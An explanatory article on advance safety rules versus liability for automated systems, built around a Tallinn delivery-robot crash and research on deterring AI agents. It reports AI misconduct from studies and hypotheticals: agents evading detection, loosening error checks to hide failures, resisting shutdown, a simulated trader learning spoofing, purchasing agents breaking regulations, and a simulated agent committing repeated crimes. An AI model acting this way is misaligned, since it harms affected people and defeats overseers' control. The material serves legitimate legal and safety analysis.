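# Advance safety rules versus punishment after harm when the acting system is automated

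## What are punishment after harm and constraint in advance?

Legislators and courts have two main ways of controlling a dangerous activity. They can leave people free to act and attach a consequence, such as damages, a fine or a prison sentence, to any harm that follows. This is called an ex post sanction. They can also impose an ex ante rule, or advance rule, which is a requirement that someone must meet before or during the activity, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Most legal systems use both against the same danger. A motorist, for example, needs a licence before driving and can be sued after hitting a pedestrian. Both approaches developed around human decisions, many of which software now makes. It steers delivery robots and driverless cars, trades shares, and runs AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction.

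### A robot at a red light

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, rolled onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light as a city bus approached. The driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus still hit the robot. *Estland*, a wire report carried by the Belgian broadcaster BRF, says the impact threw the robot across the road and the robot then left. It had gone before the police arrived, according to Loštšin's report for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (2026).

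*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an official of the city's transport company, who told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." The official was right to qualify the verb, because people flee out of fear of what happens if they stay, and nobody has suggested that the robot feared anything. Its operator, Starship Technologies, disputes that it fled. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports the company's version, which is that telemetry showed the robot pulling over to the roadside, out of danger, and waiting some minutes before going on. The company attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. It routed its robots around the junction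 while it investigated. As of early November, the register had no document on the case from a regulator or court, so this account rests on press reports and on what the two companies chose to tell reporters.

### What the law can do afterwards

If the injured passengers sue under a negligence rule, they must show that Starship failed to take reasonable care. They might argue that a careful operator would have tested its cameras at night beside bright advertisements or picked another crossing. Under strict liability, they need only show that the robot caused their injuries, and Starship pays however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability kept mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

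Product liability applies to the maker or seller of a defective product, regardless of who was using it. That distinction hardly matters for Starship, which both builds and runs its robots, but it would matter a great deal if a restaurant had bought the robot and sent it out. A regulator can separately fine a company for breaking a rule, but the money goes to the state, not the victims. A criminal court can convict a person or a company, usually only on proof of a guilty mind, and can send a person to prison. The Tallinn transport company has already raised the possibility of an offence, because a participant in an accident who leaves the scene without meeting the legal obligations may commit one. Starship also faces a civil suit in Arizona, where, Wilkins reports, a 73-year-old woman alleges that one of its robots knocked her down and kept ramming her as she tried to get up.

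All of these come after the event, so they can affect safety only through what the firm calculates beforehand, while it can still change something. Shavell models this calculation with three quantities: *x*, the amount the firm spends on care; *p(x)*, the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises; and *h*, the harm if the accident happens. The cost to society is *x* + *p(x)h*, and the best level of care minimizes that sum.

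A hypothetical robot firm faces a 10% chance each year of an accident that does €1 million of harm, so the expected harm is €100,000. Better cameras costing €40,000 would cut the chance to 2%, reducing the total of safety spending and expected harm to €60,000. A second upgrade, costing another €50,000, would cut the chance only to 1% and raise the total back to €100,000, so only the cameras are worth buying. Under strict liability, the firm makes that choice because it pays for both the precautions and any harm. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard at €40,000 of care, the firm also buys the cameras, because it then owes nothing if an accident happens, whereas spending less would risk having to pay for one.

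The two rules thus lead to the same result in the simple case, but a court needs more information to apply negligence. Besides observing the harm, which is all strict liability requires, it must determine the right level of care and how much care the firm actually took. This is difficult when the care went into software.

### What the law can do beforehand

The advance tools differ mostly in who checks what. Under type certification an authority approves a design, and every unit built to that design may then go into use. Under self-certification the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority checks afterwards. Licensing gives a firm or an operator permission to carry on an activity, and the authority can suspend it. A mandatory safeguard, or design mandate, is a rule on how a system must be built or what it must be unable to do. For the Tallinn robot that might mean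 a device that stops it at the kerb whenever its reading of the signal is uncertain, until a human has looked. (How each procedure works in practice is a longer story.)

Estonia had advance rules for these robots well before the crash. Its parliament took up a bill in March 2017 and passed it that June. The law lets robots onto pavements at up to six kilometres per hour, as Estonian World reported, and requires whoever uses one to carry liability insurance, according to a summary by the law firm Njord Law. The firm explained that robots of this size and speed were low-risk and posed no extra danger to traffic. That was a reasonable view of a slow machine bumping into a pedestrian, but in Tallinn the passengers fell because a bus braked, and a speed cap on the robot does little to prevent that. An advance rule can only guard against accidents that its drafters imagined or ones that resemble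 them.

The most ambitious advance rule for AI so far is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and, for the riskier ones, relies on conformity assessment, a check against set requirements before a product goes on the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, people harmed by these systems have only the ex post tools and whatever older safety rules apply.

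### Cases on the border

The two approaches overlap more than their definitions suggest. If the robot had crossed on red with no bus in sight and the police had fined Starship, the fine would have punished a violation that harmed nobody. It would have been an ex post sanction enforcing the ex ante rule that traffic stops at red. Much safety regulation works this way, and an advance rule with no penalty would be closer to advice. Suspending a licence after an accident also combines the two approaches, since it responds to a past event by withdrawing permission for the future.

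Compulsory insurance is a condition that a firm must meet in advance so that money is available to pay a judgment after harm occurs. Without it, a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages that a court could award.

The advertisement that Starship blames also falls under a mixed rule. Estonia's *Road Traffic Act* (Riigikogu, 2010), as in force at the end of 2025, bars signs in the protection zone beside a road from misleading road users, dazzling them or making a traffic signal hard to distinguish. A sign owner who disregards them must compensate a road user for the damage. It is not known whether the advertisement at this junction broke any of these requirements. The drafters presumably had human eyes in mind, and a sign that satisfies a human inspector could still confuse a camera.

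The two approaches differ in what triggers the legal duty. An ex ante rule binds the firm whether or not anyone has come to harm, while an ex post sanction applies only after a harm or a violation.

### What sanctions are for

Deterrence means preventing conduct by threatening a consequence that the actor foresees and wants to avoid. It is only one reason for imposing a sanction, and the others apply quite differently when a machine is involved.

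Compensation helps the victim even if it deters no one. If Starship's insurer pays the passengers' medical bills, they benefit regardless of the robot's state of mind. But compensation alone is a weak reason for having lawsuits, because ordinary insurance could deliver the money far more cheaply. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim, and concludes that the justification for liability must lie in significant part in the incentives it creates to reduce risk. If those incentives fail for automated systems, much of the case for suing over them is lost.

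Compensation and deterrence can require different sums. Damages equal to the harm *h* are enough for compensation, but deterrence requires more whenever injurers sometimes escape liability. If an injurer has to pay in only a fraction *q* of cases, damages must rise to *h/q* for the expected payment to equal the harm. An injurer who pays one time in four should therefore pay four times the harm.

Retribution is punishment imposed because the wrongdoer deserves it. It requires someone to blame, and a robot that misread a light is a poor candidate. An engineer who knew about the fault and shipped the software anyway would be a much better one, but many software errors involve no such person.

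Incapacitation makes it impossible for an offender to repeat the harm, as prison does for a burglar while the sentence lasts. This purpose of punishment carries over to machines most easily, because an authority can switch off a robot or ground a whole fleet without any machine having to understand why. Starship's detour around the junction was a mild, voluntary form of incapacitation.

### The three conditions of deterrence

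A threat of punishment deters only if the actor knows about it, wants to avoid the punishment, and can change its conduct in response. Each condition can fail for human beings. A secret law deters nobody, a penalty has little effect on someone with nothing left to lose, and no penalty prevents a crash caused by a driver's unforeseen seizure.

Another Tallinn crash meets the conditions. One of the city's few remotely driven taxis hit another vehicle after its operator stopped at a red light and then continued through the intersection. intelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* explains that Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle. The operator can know the traffic code, presumably does not want a conviction, and could have waited. The threat of punishment did not prevent this crash, as such threats often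 don't, but it applied to a person who could respond to it.

Now put the delivery robot through the same test. It was the proximate actor, the person or system whose action directly produces the harm. A description of the penalty could sit in its memory, but that would not make the penalty something it wanted to avoid. Nor could it have resolved to be more careful. A person who worries about a fine looks twice at a confusing signal, whereas a robot looks twice if an engineer has programmed it to. (Some newer AI systems can read a threat and reason about it, which makes them a harder case than this one.)

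A statute of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, defines a road user as "a person who participates in traffic as a pedestrian or a driver", so a robot cannot be one. The Act instead identifies the robot's "user", the person or company that directly possesses it and uses it in traffic. A customer who receives a delivery but has no substantive control over the robot is not its user. Setting the robot's path and stopping instructions counts as "controlling" it, but only to the extent that the robot follows them. Read literally, that suggests that when a robot goes through a light where it was instructed to stop, the person who gave the instructions was not controlling it at that moment. That would leave the company, as the robot's user.

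A company can satisfy the three conditions, though each takes more steps than it does for a driver. Its lawyers can read the statute. It wants to avoid liability if the sums are large enough to matter and it has assets to lose. The third condition is harder to meet, because the company can change the robot's conduct only as far as its engineers can find and fix the fault. Starship's robots make 100,000 road crossings a day, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*, and the company has data from about 200 million. At that rate, an error that occurs once in a million crossings happens about every ten days. The company's head of operations said that "exceptional situations do occur" after an incident in which the company seems to have been unprepared, despite that experience, for a particular combination of darkness, advertising and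 signal placement.

### Dogs, boilers and software

None of this should be alarming in itself, because the law has dealt with undeterrable things for centuries. The threat of damages cannot deter a dog, but at common law an owner who knew that a dog was dangerous was liable for its bites without any proof of carelessness, and leash and muzzle rules constrained the dog in advance. The law also used both approaches for steam boilers. A United States statute of 1838 required inspections of steamboat boilers and, in lawsuits by the injured, made the bursting of a boiler prima facie evidence of negligence. Congress added pressure tests and licences for engineers in 1852. Liability could not deter a boiler, but the owner met all the conditions of deterrence and could lower the pressure.

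One reasonable view is that automation changes very little. Starship is in the same position as the boiler's owner, so the law should make it pay for harm, require inspections of its robots, or both. This view has strong arguments behind it, and anyone who thinks software needs a new kind of law has to explain why it is wrong.

The explanation probably starts with the fact that the software, unlike the dog and the boiler, replaces a person who was already under threat of legal punishment. A bicycle courier who runs a red light risks a fine and a broken leg. Neither risk restrains a robot courier, so something in the company's design process has to restrain it instead.

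It is also harder to predict what the software will do than it was to predict that a boiler would burst under too much pressure. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic tried again months later with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but Anthropic already wanted to fix the problem and had full access to the system, and its improvements still did not carry over to a different office, so it is not obvious that a larger penalty would have helped.

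There may also be no single owner. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that legislators can divide responsibility among human actors with clearly separate roles, which they think becomes brittle for AI agents. One company may train the model, a second may build a product on it and a third may put the product to work, each knowing things the others don't. The threat of punishment may then fall on a company that could not have prevented the harm.

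However, a company can send a corrected program to every robot in its fleet, whereas fining a human courier changes only that courier's behavior. Copying software also spreads faults across the fleet, so how much the threat of punishing the company can achieve depends on whether its engineers can find a fault before it appears in traffic.

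## Can an automated system itself be deterred?

The Tallinn robot could not be deterred, partly because nobody had given it anything to lose. Route-planning software already weighs quantities such as time and battery charge against each other, and an engineer could add fines to them. Some legal scholars think this would make a machine deterrable, perhaps more reliably than a person. Others reply that a number in a program isn't a threat. The dispute used to be mostly conceptual, but since 2025 several research groups have told AI agents about penalties, or imposed penalties on them, and measured what the agents did next.

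### A red light in code

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019), an article on what courts can do after a robot causes harm, describes two ways to read a red light. On the normative view, the light forbids crossing, and fines exist because the police can't physically stop everyone. On the economic view, the fine is the price of crossing, and a driver who is willing to pay it may cross. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes attributed the economic view to a "bad man", who cares about the law only for its consequences to him. Unlike most drivers, a programmer has to choose between the two views, because the prohibition has to go into the code in some definite form.

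It can go in as an if-then rule: if the light is red, do not enter the junction. Lemley and Casey compare this to an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, because the benefit of crossing plays no part in the decision. Or it can go in as a negative weight, a number that the program subtracts from the value of crossing on red. That works like a liability rule, which lets people do the harmful thing as long as they pay for it. (An infinite negative weight has the same effect as the if-then rule.)

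Suppose the fine is $500 and the police catch 2% of offenders. The expected fine is then $10. A machine whose program values the time saved at $12 runs the light, provided the road is clear enough that the risk of a crash adds almost nothing to the expected cost. To stop it, the state would have to raise the fine above $600 or catch more than 2.4% of offenders. A machine with the if-then rule waits whatever the fine or the chance of being caught, even when it shouldn't. Lemley and Casey imagine a car that obeys the light while a truck bears down on its occupant. People understand "don't run a red light" to mean something like "don't, unless you have a good reason and it seems safe", but a programmer has to think of the exceptions and write them down. Lemley and Casey therefore expect most robots to weigh costs against benefits, which would make them Holmes's bad man by design. Since 2019,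 language models have made the choice between the two designs less stark because they can follow an instruction with a vague exception, although vague exceptions cause problems of their own.

If Starship's account is right, neither form of the rule would have helped in Tallinn, because both can change the software's choices only when it recognizes that the light is red. If the software puts the chance of red at 1%, the expected fine falls from $10 to ten cents and the if-then rule never triggers.

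### A machine that counts fines as costs

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, take the economic view close to its limit. They discuss conduct that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose, but for which no person is criminally responsible. Their main example is a trading program that is set to maximize profit and learns spoofing through trial and error. Spoofing means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. The designers neither intended this nor could reasonably have foreseen it, and the program has no grasp of moral reasons, so nobody can be convicted. Nerantzi and Sartor suggest that lawyers ask whether they can deter the program instead of looking for someone to blame.

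Nerantzi and Sartor draw on the economist Gary Becker, who proposed in 1968 that offenders compare the expected gain from a crime with the expected penalty. Critics have since objected that real offenders don't calculate like this, and that punishing people merely to influence behavior treats them as instruments. Neither objection applies when the offender is software, because designers build it to calculate and it has no moral rights. Nerantzi and Sartor call such a program a *machina economica*. It predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, scores them with a utility function that includes its user's money, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

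In Nerantzi and Sartor's worked example, undetected manipulation scores 10. Detected manipulation scores 8, because the user's reputation suffers, and honest trading scores 2 either way. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation has an expected score of (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 10) = 9.6, so the program manipulates. A sanction of 100 lowers the 8 to −92 and the expected score to −10.4, so the program trades honestly. The table adds a case they don't work through, with a 5% chance of detection.

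| Sanction | Chance of detection | Expected score of manipulation | Score of honest trading | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 9.6 | 2 | Manipulates |
| 100 | 20% | −10.4 | 2 | Trades honestly |
| 100 | 5% | 4.9 | 2 | Manipulates |

At 20% detection, a sanction above 38 is enough, but at 5% it must exceed 158. Becker's remedy for rare detection was a harsher penalty. That seems unfair to the few people who are caught, because they suffer for all the rest, but Lemley and Casey point out that nobody needs to worry about fairness between robots. Setting the penalty would still require an estimate of how many offenses go unnoticed, which is hard to make for a new technology.

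The last row of the table also suggests that a program can improve its score either by obeying the law or by making detection less likely. Software that could discover spoofing on its own might well learn to avoid detection too, and a larger sanction makes avoiding detection more valuable.

Nerantzi and Sartor consider simply forbidding the program to spoof. They call a program that checks each action against the law a *machina legalis*, and they accept that engineers could build one. They prefer a program that weighs penalties against profit, because a single mechanism then handles both profit and law, and because civil law sometimes wants people to break a rule and pay, as when a factory compensates its neighbors for pollution and keeps making something useful. That argument is fair for factories but much weaker for their main example, market manipulation, which they say should ideally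 never happen. They also worry that an absolute ban leaves no room for defenses such as necessity, but it is hard to think of an emergency that calls for spoofing.

### Deterrence or a design mandate?

A *machina economica* responds to fines only because somebody programmed it to count money. Many programs don't count money, and Lemley and Casey note that no fine will deter a robot running one of them. A parole algorithm might minimize reoffending, and a surgical robot might maximize successful operations. To build a penalty into either, engineers would have to convert dollars into units of whatever the program optimizes and predict what a jury would award for an injury that hasn't happened yet. Pricing injuries could itself raise the award, because jurors have reacted with horror to company memos that weighed lives against costs.

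Few firms will do all this voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. *AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, proposes that developers build a legal compliance mechanism into AI agents, possibly an "AI deterrence formula" of the kind Nerantzi and Sartor describe, and that the state punish people who fail to do so. This looks very much like a design mandate, enforced by the threat of punishing humans.

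One test of whether fines still deter an automated system is whether its behavior would change if the state quietly stopped collecting them. If engineers have typed the fine into the program as a fixed number, the program would go on avoiding a penalty that no longer existed, so the fine functions as a design mandate. If the program instead maximizes its user's actual bank balance and revises its estimates from experience, its behavior would follow real enforcement, and a legislature could change that behavior by raising the fine, without anyone editing the code. This has the structure of deterrence, even though nothing in the machine resembles fear.

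Nerantzi and Sartor's trader could learn about fines from experience, because its score depends on its user's finances. But a program that learns only from experience has to break the law and be fined, probably several times, before the fine affects its behavior, whereas a person can read the statute first. To avoid those early offenses, engineers would probably enter the amount of the fine into the program themselves.

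### What a stake in the outcome would teach

DeBardeleben (2026), a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is much more skeptical. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* discusses what happens when an AI agent takes over work from a scientist. Suppose a physics simulation keeps failing. A scientist could make it finish by loosening a check that detects errors, but knows that the shortcut could later damage their career. An agent told to finish the simulation might loosen the same check. The laboratory can then retrain the agent, take away its tools or switch it off, but the agent had no career at stake when it made the choice. The consequences affect the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

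An agent's ability to foresee consequences doesn't help much either. It may correctly predict that loosening a check will hide an error and loosen it anyway, if finishing the task counts for more than avoiding the error. A defender of the *machina economica* would answer that the designer should penalize hidden errors heavily enough to outweigh the value of finishing. That works for a program with an explicit utility function that someone can edit. DeBardeleben is mainly concerned with agents built on large language models, which have no such function to edit. Often they carry nothing over from one call to the next unless developers add a memory. So the two sides disagree less than it first appears, because they have different machines in mind.

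One way to make an automated agent deterrable is to give it something to lose, such as an interest in its own continued operation. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority, which would "convert a delegation problem into an evasion problem". Sanctions would have to be reliable and give the agent no new reason to escape control, which is a demanding standard. The warning seems right. Threats have the same side effect on people, as when a driver flees a crash to avoid punishment. But the law has to work with the survival instinct people already have, whereas designers would be deliberately introducing the problem in machines.

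Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, think there is a coherent case for punishing an AI system itself. Courts already convict corporations, and some strict-liability offenses need no guilty mind. Convicting an AI system might also deter others and express society's condemnation. They still reject the idea, because it could have significant drawbacks and would certainly require radical changes to the law. They would rather make modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people and perhaps expand civil liability, though that liability might not reach the right firm. Punishing the system may also add little deterrence. If a court ordered a trading program destroyed, the order would presumably deter other owners by costing the program's owner money, and a fine on the owner would do that directly.

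### Telling, training and sanctioning

People use "punishing a model" to mean three different procedures, and much of the confusion about whether it works comes from treating them as one.

An operator can tell a model about a penalty by adding a sentence about fines to its instructions. That sentence influences the model's next output but doesn't change the model itself.

A developer can *penalize a model in training* by giving some outputs a low score and adjusting the model's parameters so that those outputs become less likely. This can be very effective, but it alters the program itself, which a threat does not do to a person. It can also backfire. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to fly to the middle of a circle. Whenever the drone strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone soon began flying out of the circle whenever it came near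 the edge, because leaving was the quickest way to the middle. What looked like a punishment was working as a reward.

An authority can *sanction* a system after an act by deducting from its account, restricting its tools or shutting it down. Shutting it down stops that copy from acting, but this is incapacitation rather than deterrence. For a sanction to deter, it has to influence the system's next decision, either through text in its memory or through a change to its parameters.

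None of the experiments below penalized a model in training. They all tested telling, and one of them tested sanctioning as well.

### Simulated shoplifters

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that looks most favourable to deterrence. The researchers generated 10,000 fictional people with realistic mixtures of age, income, education, religion, drug use and gang contact, and had a language model decide what each would do in a tempting situation. The three situations were a chance to steal from a luxury shop, a bar fight with a bottle within reach, and an opportunity to trade sex for money. Each offered two legal options and one illegal one. The researchers varied how severe the fictional person believed the punishment would be, using six levels from no consequences to extremely severe ones.

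Simulated crime fell steadily as the punishment grew. For the country the study calls Country A, the model Qwen2.5-72B chose the illegal option far more often when the text stated that "people rarely get in trouble for it". Once the text reached the fourth of the six levels, which described serious consequences as likely, the model did not choose the illegal option for anyone in any of the three situations.

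That zero is suspicious, because real countries threaten thieves with serious consequences and still have thieves. The study's comparison with real crime rates has problems too. With no information about punishment, Qwen had 1.16% of Country A's fictional people steal, against a recorded theft rate of 1.35% per head. The close match may be luck, because the share of people who steal when faced with an unguarded handbag is a different quantity from recorded thefts per head. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, had 36% of people in one developing country and 41% in another commit the bar-room assault, where the recorded rates are 0.01% and 0.03%. Wang and colleagues suggest that developing countries under-report crime, which they surely do, but not by the factor of more than a thousand needed to explain these gaps.

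A smaller simulation in the same study used the model DeepSeek-Chat to run a company and three workers in conflict over pay, hours and safety. When simulated legislators raised the fine for one form of exploitation, the company agent switched to another that the law didn't yet cover. This is a believable response from a profit-maximizing agent, and it suggests that a fine often moves the harm elsewhere.

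### A fine that made compliance worse

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (August 2026) set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a company's chat system, told them to watch costs, and had them buy toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and in its firmest wording it required a supplier with a particular environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier without the certificate charged $2,800 and the cheapest with it charged $5,200, so obeying the law cost the company an extra $2,400 and also meant slower delivery. Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination of conditions 25 times.

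The experiment compared three theories of why people obey rules. Becker's version of deterrence theory predicts that compliance rises with the size and likelihood of the penalty, regardless of how the rule is worded. Legitimacy theory holds that people obey because they accept the authority behind the rule, so compliance should depend on who is speaking and whether the rule is a command. Social-norms theory holds that people are guided by what others do and what others approve of.

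Ten of the twelve models complied every time when the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty. The researchers then added a $2,400 fine and a note that an audit was unlikely. The fine equals the saving, so breaking the law is cheaper on average unless detection is certain. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. Okamoto and colleagues connect the drop to Gneezy and Rustichini's well-known study of daycare centers, in which a fine for collecting children late led more parents to come late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

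This striking result doesn't hold for every model. Five of the twelve stayed at 100% despite the small fine, and some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, given 25 trials. The result could also be consistent with deterrence theory, because a prompt that mentions no penalty doesn't tell the model that the penalty is zero. The model may assume that a law with no stated penalty is seriously enforced, so learning that audits are rare and the fine is modest would lower the expected penalty. *Law in Silico* fits this reading, because simulated crime there also jumped when the text included a statement that nobody got into trouble. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to state a fine without mentioning the likelihood of an audit.

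Wording strongly affected some models' compliance, contrary to what deterrence theory predicts. When the prompt mentioned that the regulation existed, again without a penalty, GPT-OSS complied 96% of the time and Qwen 3.5 Flash 100%, but Gemini complied only 40% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash 19%. Okamoto and colleagues interpret the steadier models' compliance as evidence for legitimacy theory. It may be weaker evidence than they suggest, because a model that has learned to follow whatever its operator writes would produce the same numbers without any view about the state's authority. A message from inside the company could also undo much of the compliance. A manager's blanket permission to choose any vendor reduced it to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty.

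The social cue that another company had been fined raised compliance under the small fine from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. Because this cue contains information about enforcement as well as norms, the result supports deterrence theory at least as well as it supports an explanation based on norms. News that another company had escaped an audit had a weaker effect, clearly lowering compliance in only two models.

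An employee's claim that the purchase was urgent reduced compliance more than any change to penalties or norms. When the regulation was also loosely worded and carried a small fine, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what users asked returned only Qwen to 100% compliance. The models seem to read "certified suppliers only" as "certified suppliers only, unless the purchase is urgent", a vague exception that an if-then rule lacks.

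### The agent that drew 54 sanctions

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) imposed penalties on agents rather than only telling them about penalties. They built a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. The agents could talk, work, vote and move about, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Crime brought rewards such as Influence, a score that raised an agent's pay. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in town, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. In half the runs, reports were proven at random, with the probability set to the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes. In the other half, a signed record of every action made proof certain.

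Over ten runs of two simulated days each, the agents committed 272 crimes and received 57 sanctions. One agent, named Anchor, committed 233 of the crimes and received 54 of the sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, so a sanction gave it more of what it had been instructed to create. Agents also committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them.

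Crime was profitable in the study, so the results don't show that sanctions fail to deter AI agents. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, and a proven report took away 210. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven. A perfectly rational *machina economica* in Anchor's position would also have continued, and would have stopped only if the reporting rate had passed 38%. Anchor's reasoning suggests that a larger penalty wouldn't have deterred it, but the study did not test one.

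In an earlier set of runs, where agents could report only at the police station, the other nine agents committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with enforcement and uncertain proof, and 9 with certain proof. Anchor's total rose from 152 to 249 and then 251. The numbers are small and vary widely between runs, but enforcement seems to have restrained the agents whose instructions didn't call for violence. It probably did so because the agents were told about it. Every agent's instructions explained how enforcement worked, while those runs produced only 28 proven reports in total. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it.

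They also tested rules that software enforced directly. In eight runs, a program checked each action before it took effect and refused all four kinds of crime. It refused 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. Refusals deterred Anchor no more than sanctions had, but its attempts no longer hurt anyone. The drop from 233 crimes to zero follows from the design, since every crime in this town was a tool call and the program blocked those calls. The agents could still insult or mislead each other, and nobody counted how often they did. In a run that allowed a fixed quota of each crime, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching, much as the simulated company had moved from one form of exploitation to the next.

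A technical rule also depends on whoever operates it. In another experiment the agents belonged to three organizations, one of which ran the checks for everybody. When that organization cheated, its own agent committed 71 crimes and it had innocent agents sanctioned 55 times on false reports. When each organization checked the others' actions for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing. (The researchers designed the system that makes this possible, and they declare the interest. They also registered their hypotheses in advance and published all the runs.)

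### Why the results differ, and what role-play leaves out

These results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Penalties changed conduct where they outweighed the gain and the agent's instructions gave it some reason to care, as with the fictional shoplifters and the $7,200 fine. Where the penalty was smaller than the gain, several purchasing agents broke the law, and so did Anchor, whose instructions also pointed towards violence. The model matters too. Gemini and GPT-OSS received the same sentence about a small fine, and one mostly broke the law while the other never did.

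Time may be another difference. *Law in Silico* asked for a single decision about each shoplifter, whereas Anchor had to apply the lesson of one sanction in the next hour. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, offers some evidence that models are bad at this. In one game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Human players typically start by giving about half and give less as they see what others do. Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes gave the same amount throughout or gave more, and they didn't cut their contributions in the final round even when the instructions identified it. Teo concludes that the models choose a style of play based on the type of game and then don't revise it. Something similar happened in the simulated town, where honest agents filed three complaints with the cheating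 organization on the first day and 24 on the second, although it never upheld one. But Teo's models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models that did turn selfish in the last round. Newer agents with good memories may learn from a sanction better than these did.

A deeper limit of all these studies is that the penalty fell on somebody other than the model. A fictional shoplifter faced prison, the fine would have come out of an employer's budget, and Anchor's lost points belonged to a character in a game. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about crime and punishment, so like a novelist, it can write a shoplifter who fears prison without being afraid itself. *Law in Silico* is therefore better evidence of what the model has learned about people than of what would restrain the model. It is unclear what a penalty on the model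 itself would consist of, and DeBardeleben's warning about evasion would apply to building one in.

This problem affects the purchasing experiment least, because an agent that buys toner for a company does roughly the same thing in the test as it would at work. The experiment shows that a sentence about a penalty can change what an agent does. But any other sentence the agent reads could weaken that effect, and an employee in a hurry can add one at any time.

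## When does economic theory favour rules in advance over liability afterwards?

Most software responds to a penalty only if somebody designs it to, so a legislature that wants safer machines has to influence the firms that make and run them. It can make those firms pay for harm or tell them in advance which precautions to take. Economists compared the two approaches in the 1980s, using models of firms that might run a dam, a hotel or a nuclear plant.

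*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors in the choice: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. Liability is favored when the firm knows more, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the better-informed party. Limited assets and a chance of escaping a lawsuit favor advance rules, because they weaken the threat of damages but don't exempt the firm from requirements it must meet before it starts. Administrative costs tend to favor liability, because courts are needed only after an accident.

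### One safeguard, three firms

Suppose a firm runs a system with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. A safeguard costing $0.5 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. This would reduce expected harm from $1 million to $0.1 million a year, a drop of $0.9 million, so the safeguard is well worth its price. The table shows what three firms would save by buying it under strict liability, in millions of dollars a year.

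| Firm | Expected damages without safeguard | Expected damages with safeguard | Saving | Buys for 0.5? | Saving if courts double damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes | 1.80 |
| Has only $10 million in assets | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | No | 0.09 |
| Solvent, but pays for half of its accidents | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | No | 0.90 |

The fully liable firm buys the safeguard, and no official needs to know that the safeguard exists.

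The firm with $10 million in assets is judgment-proof. It can't lose more than it has, so it treats a $100 million accident as a $10 million one. It would need about $56 million in assets for the safeguard to pay for itself. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that large firms can have the same problem, using the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

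The half-liable firm has plenty of money, but some of its victims can't trace the harm to it or don't think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. It saves $0.45 million, which is slightly less than the price.

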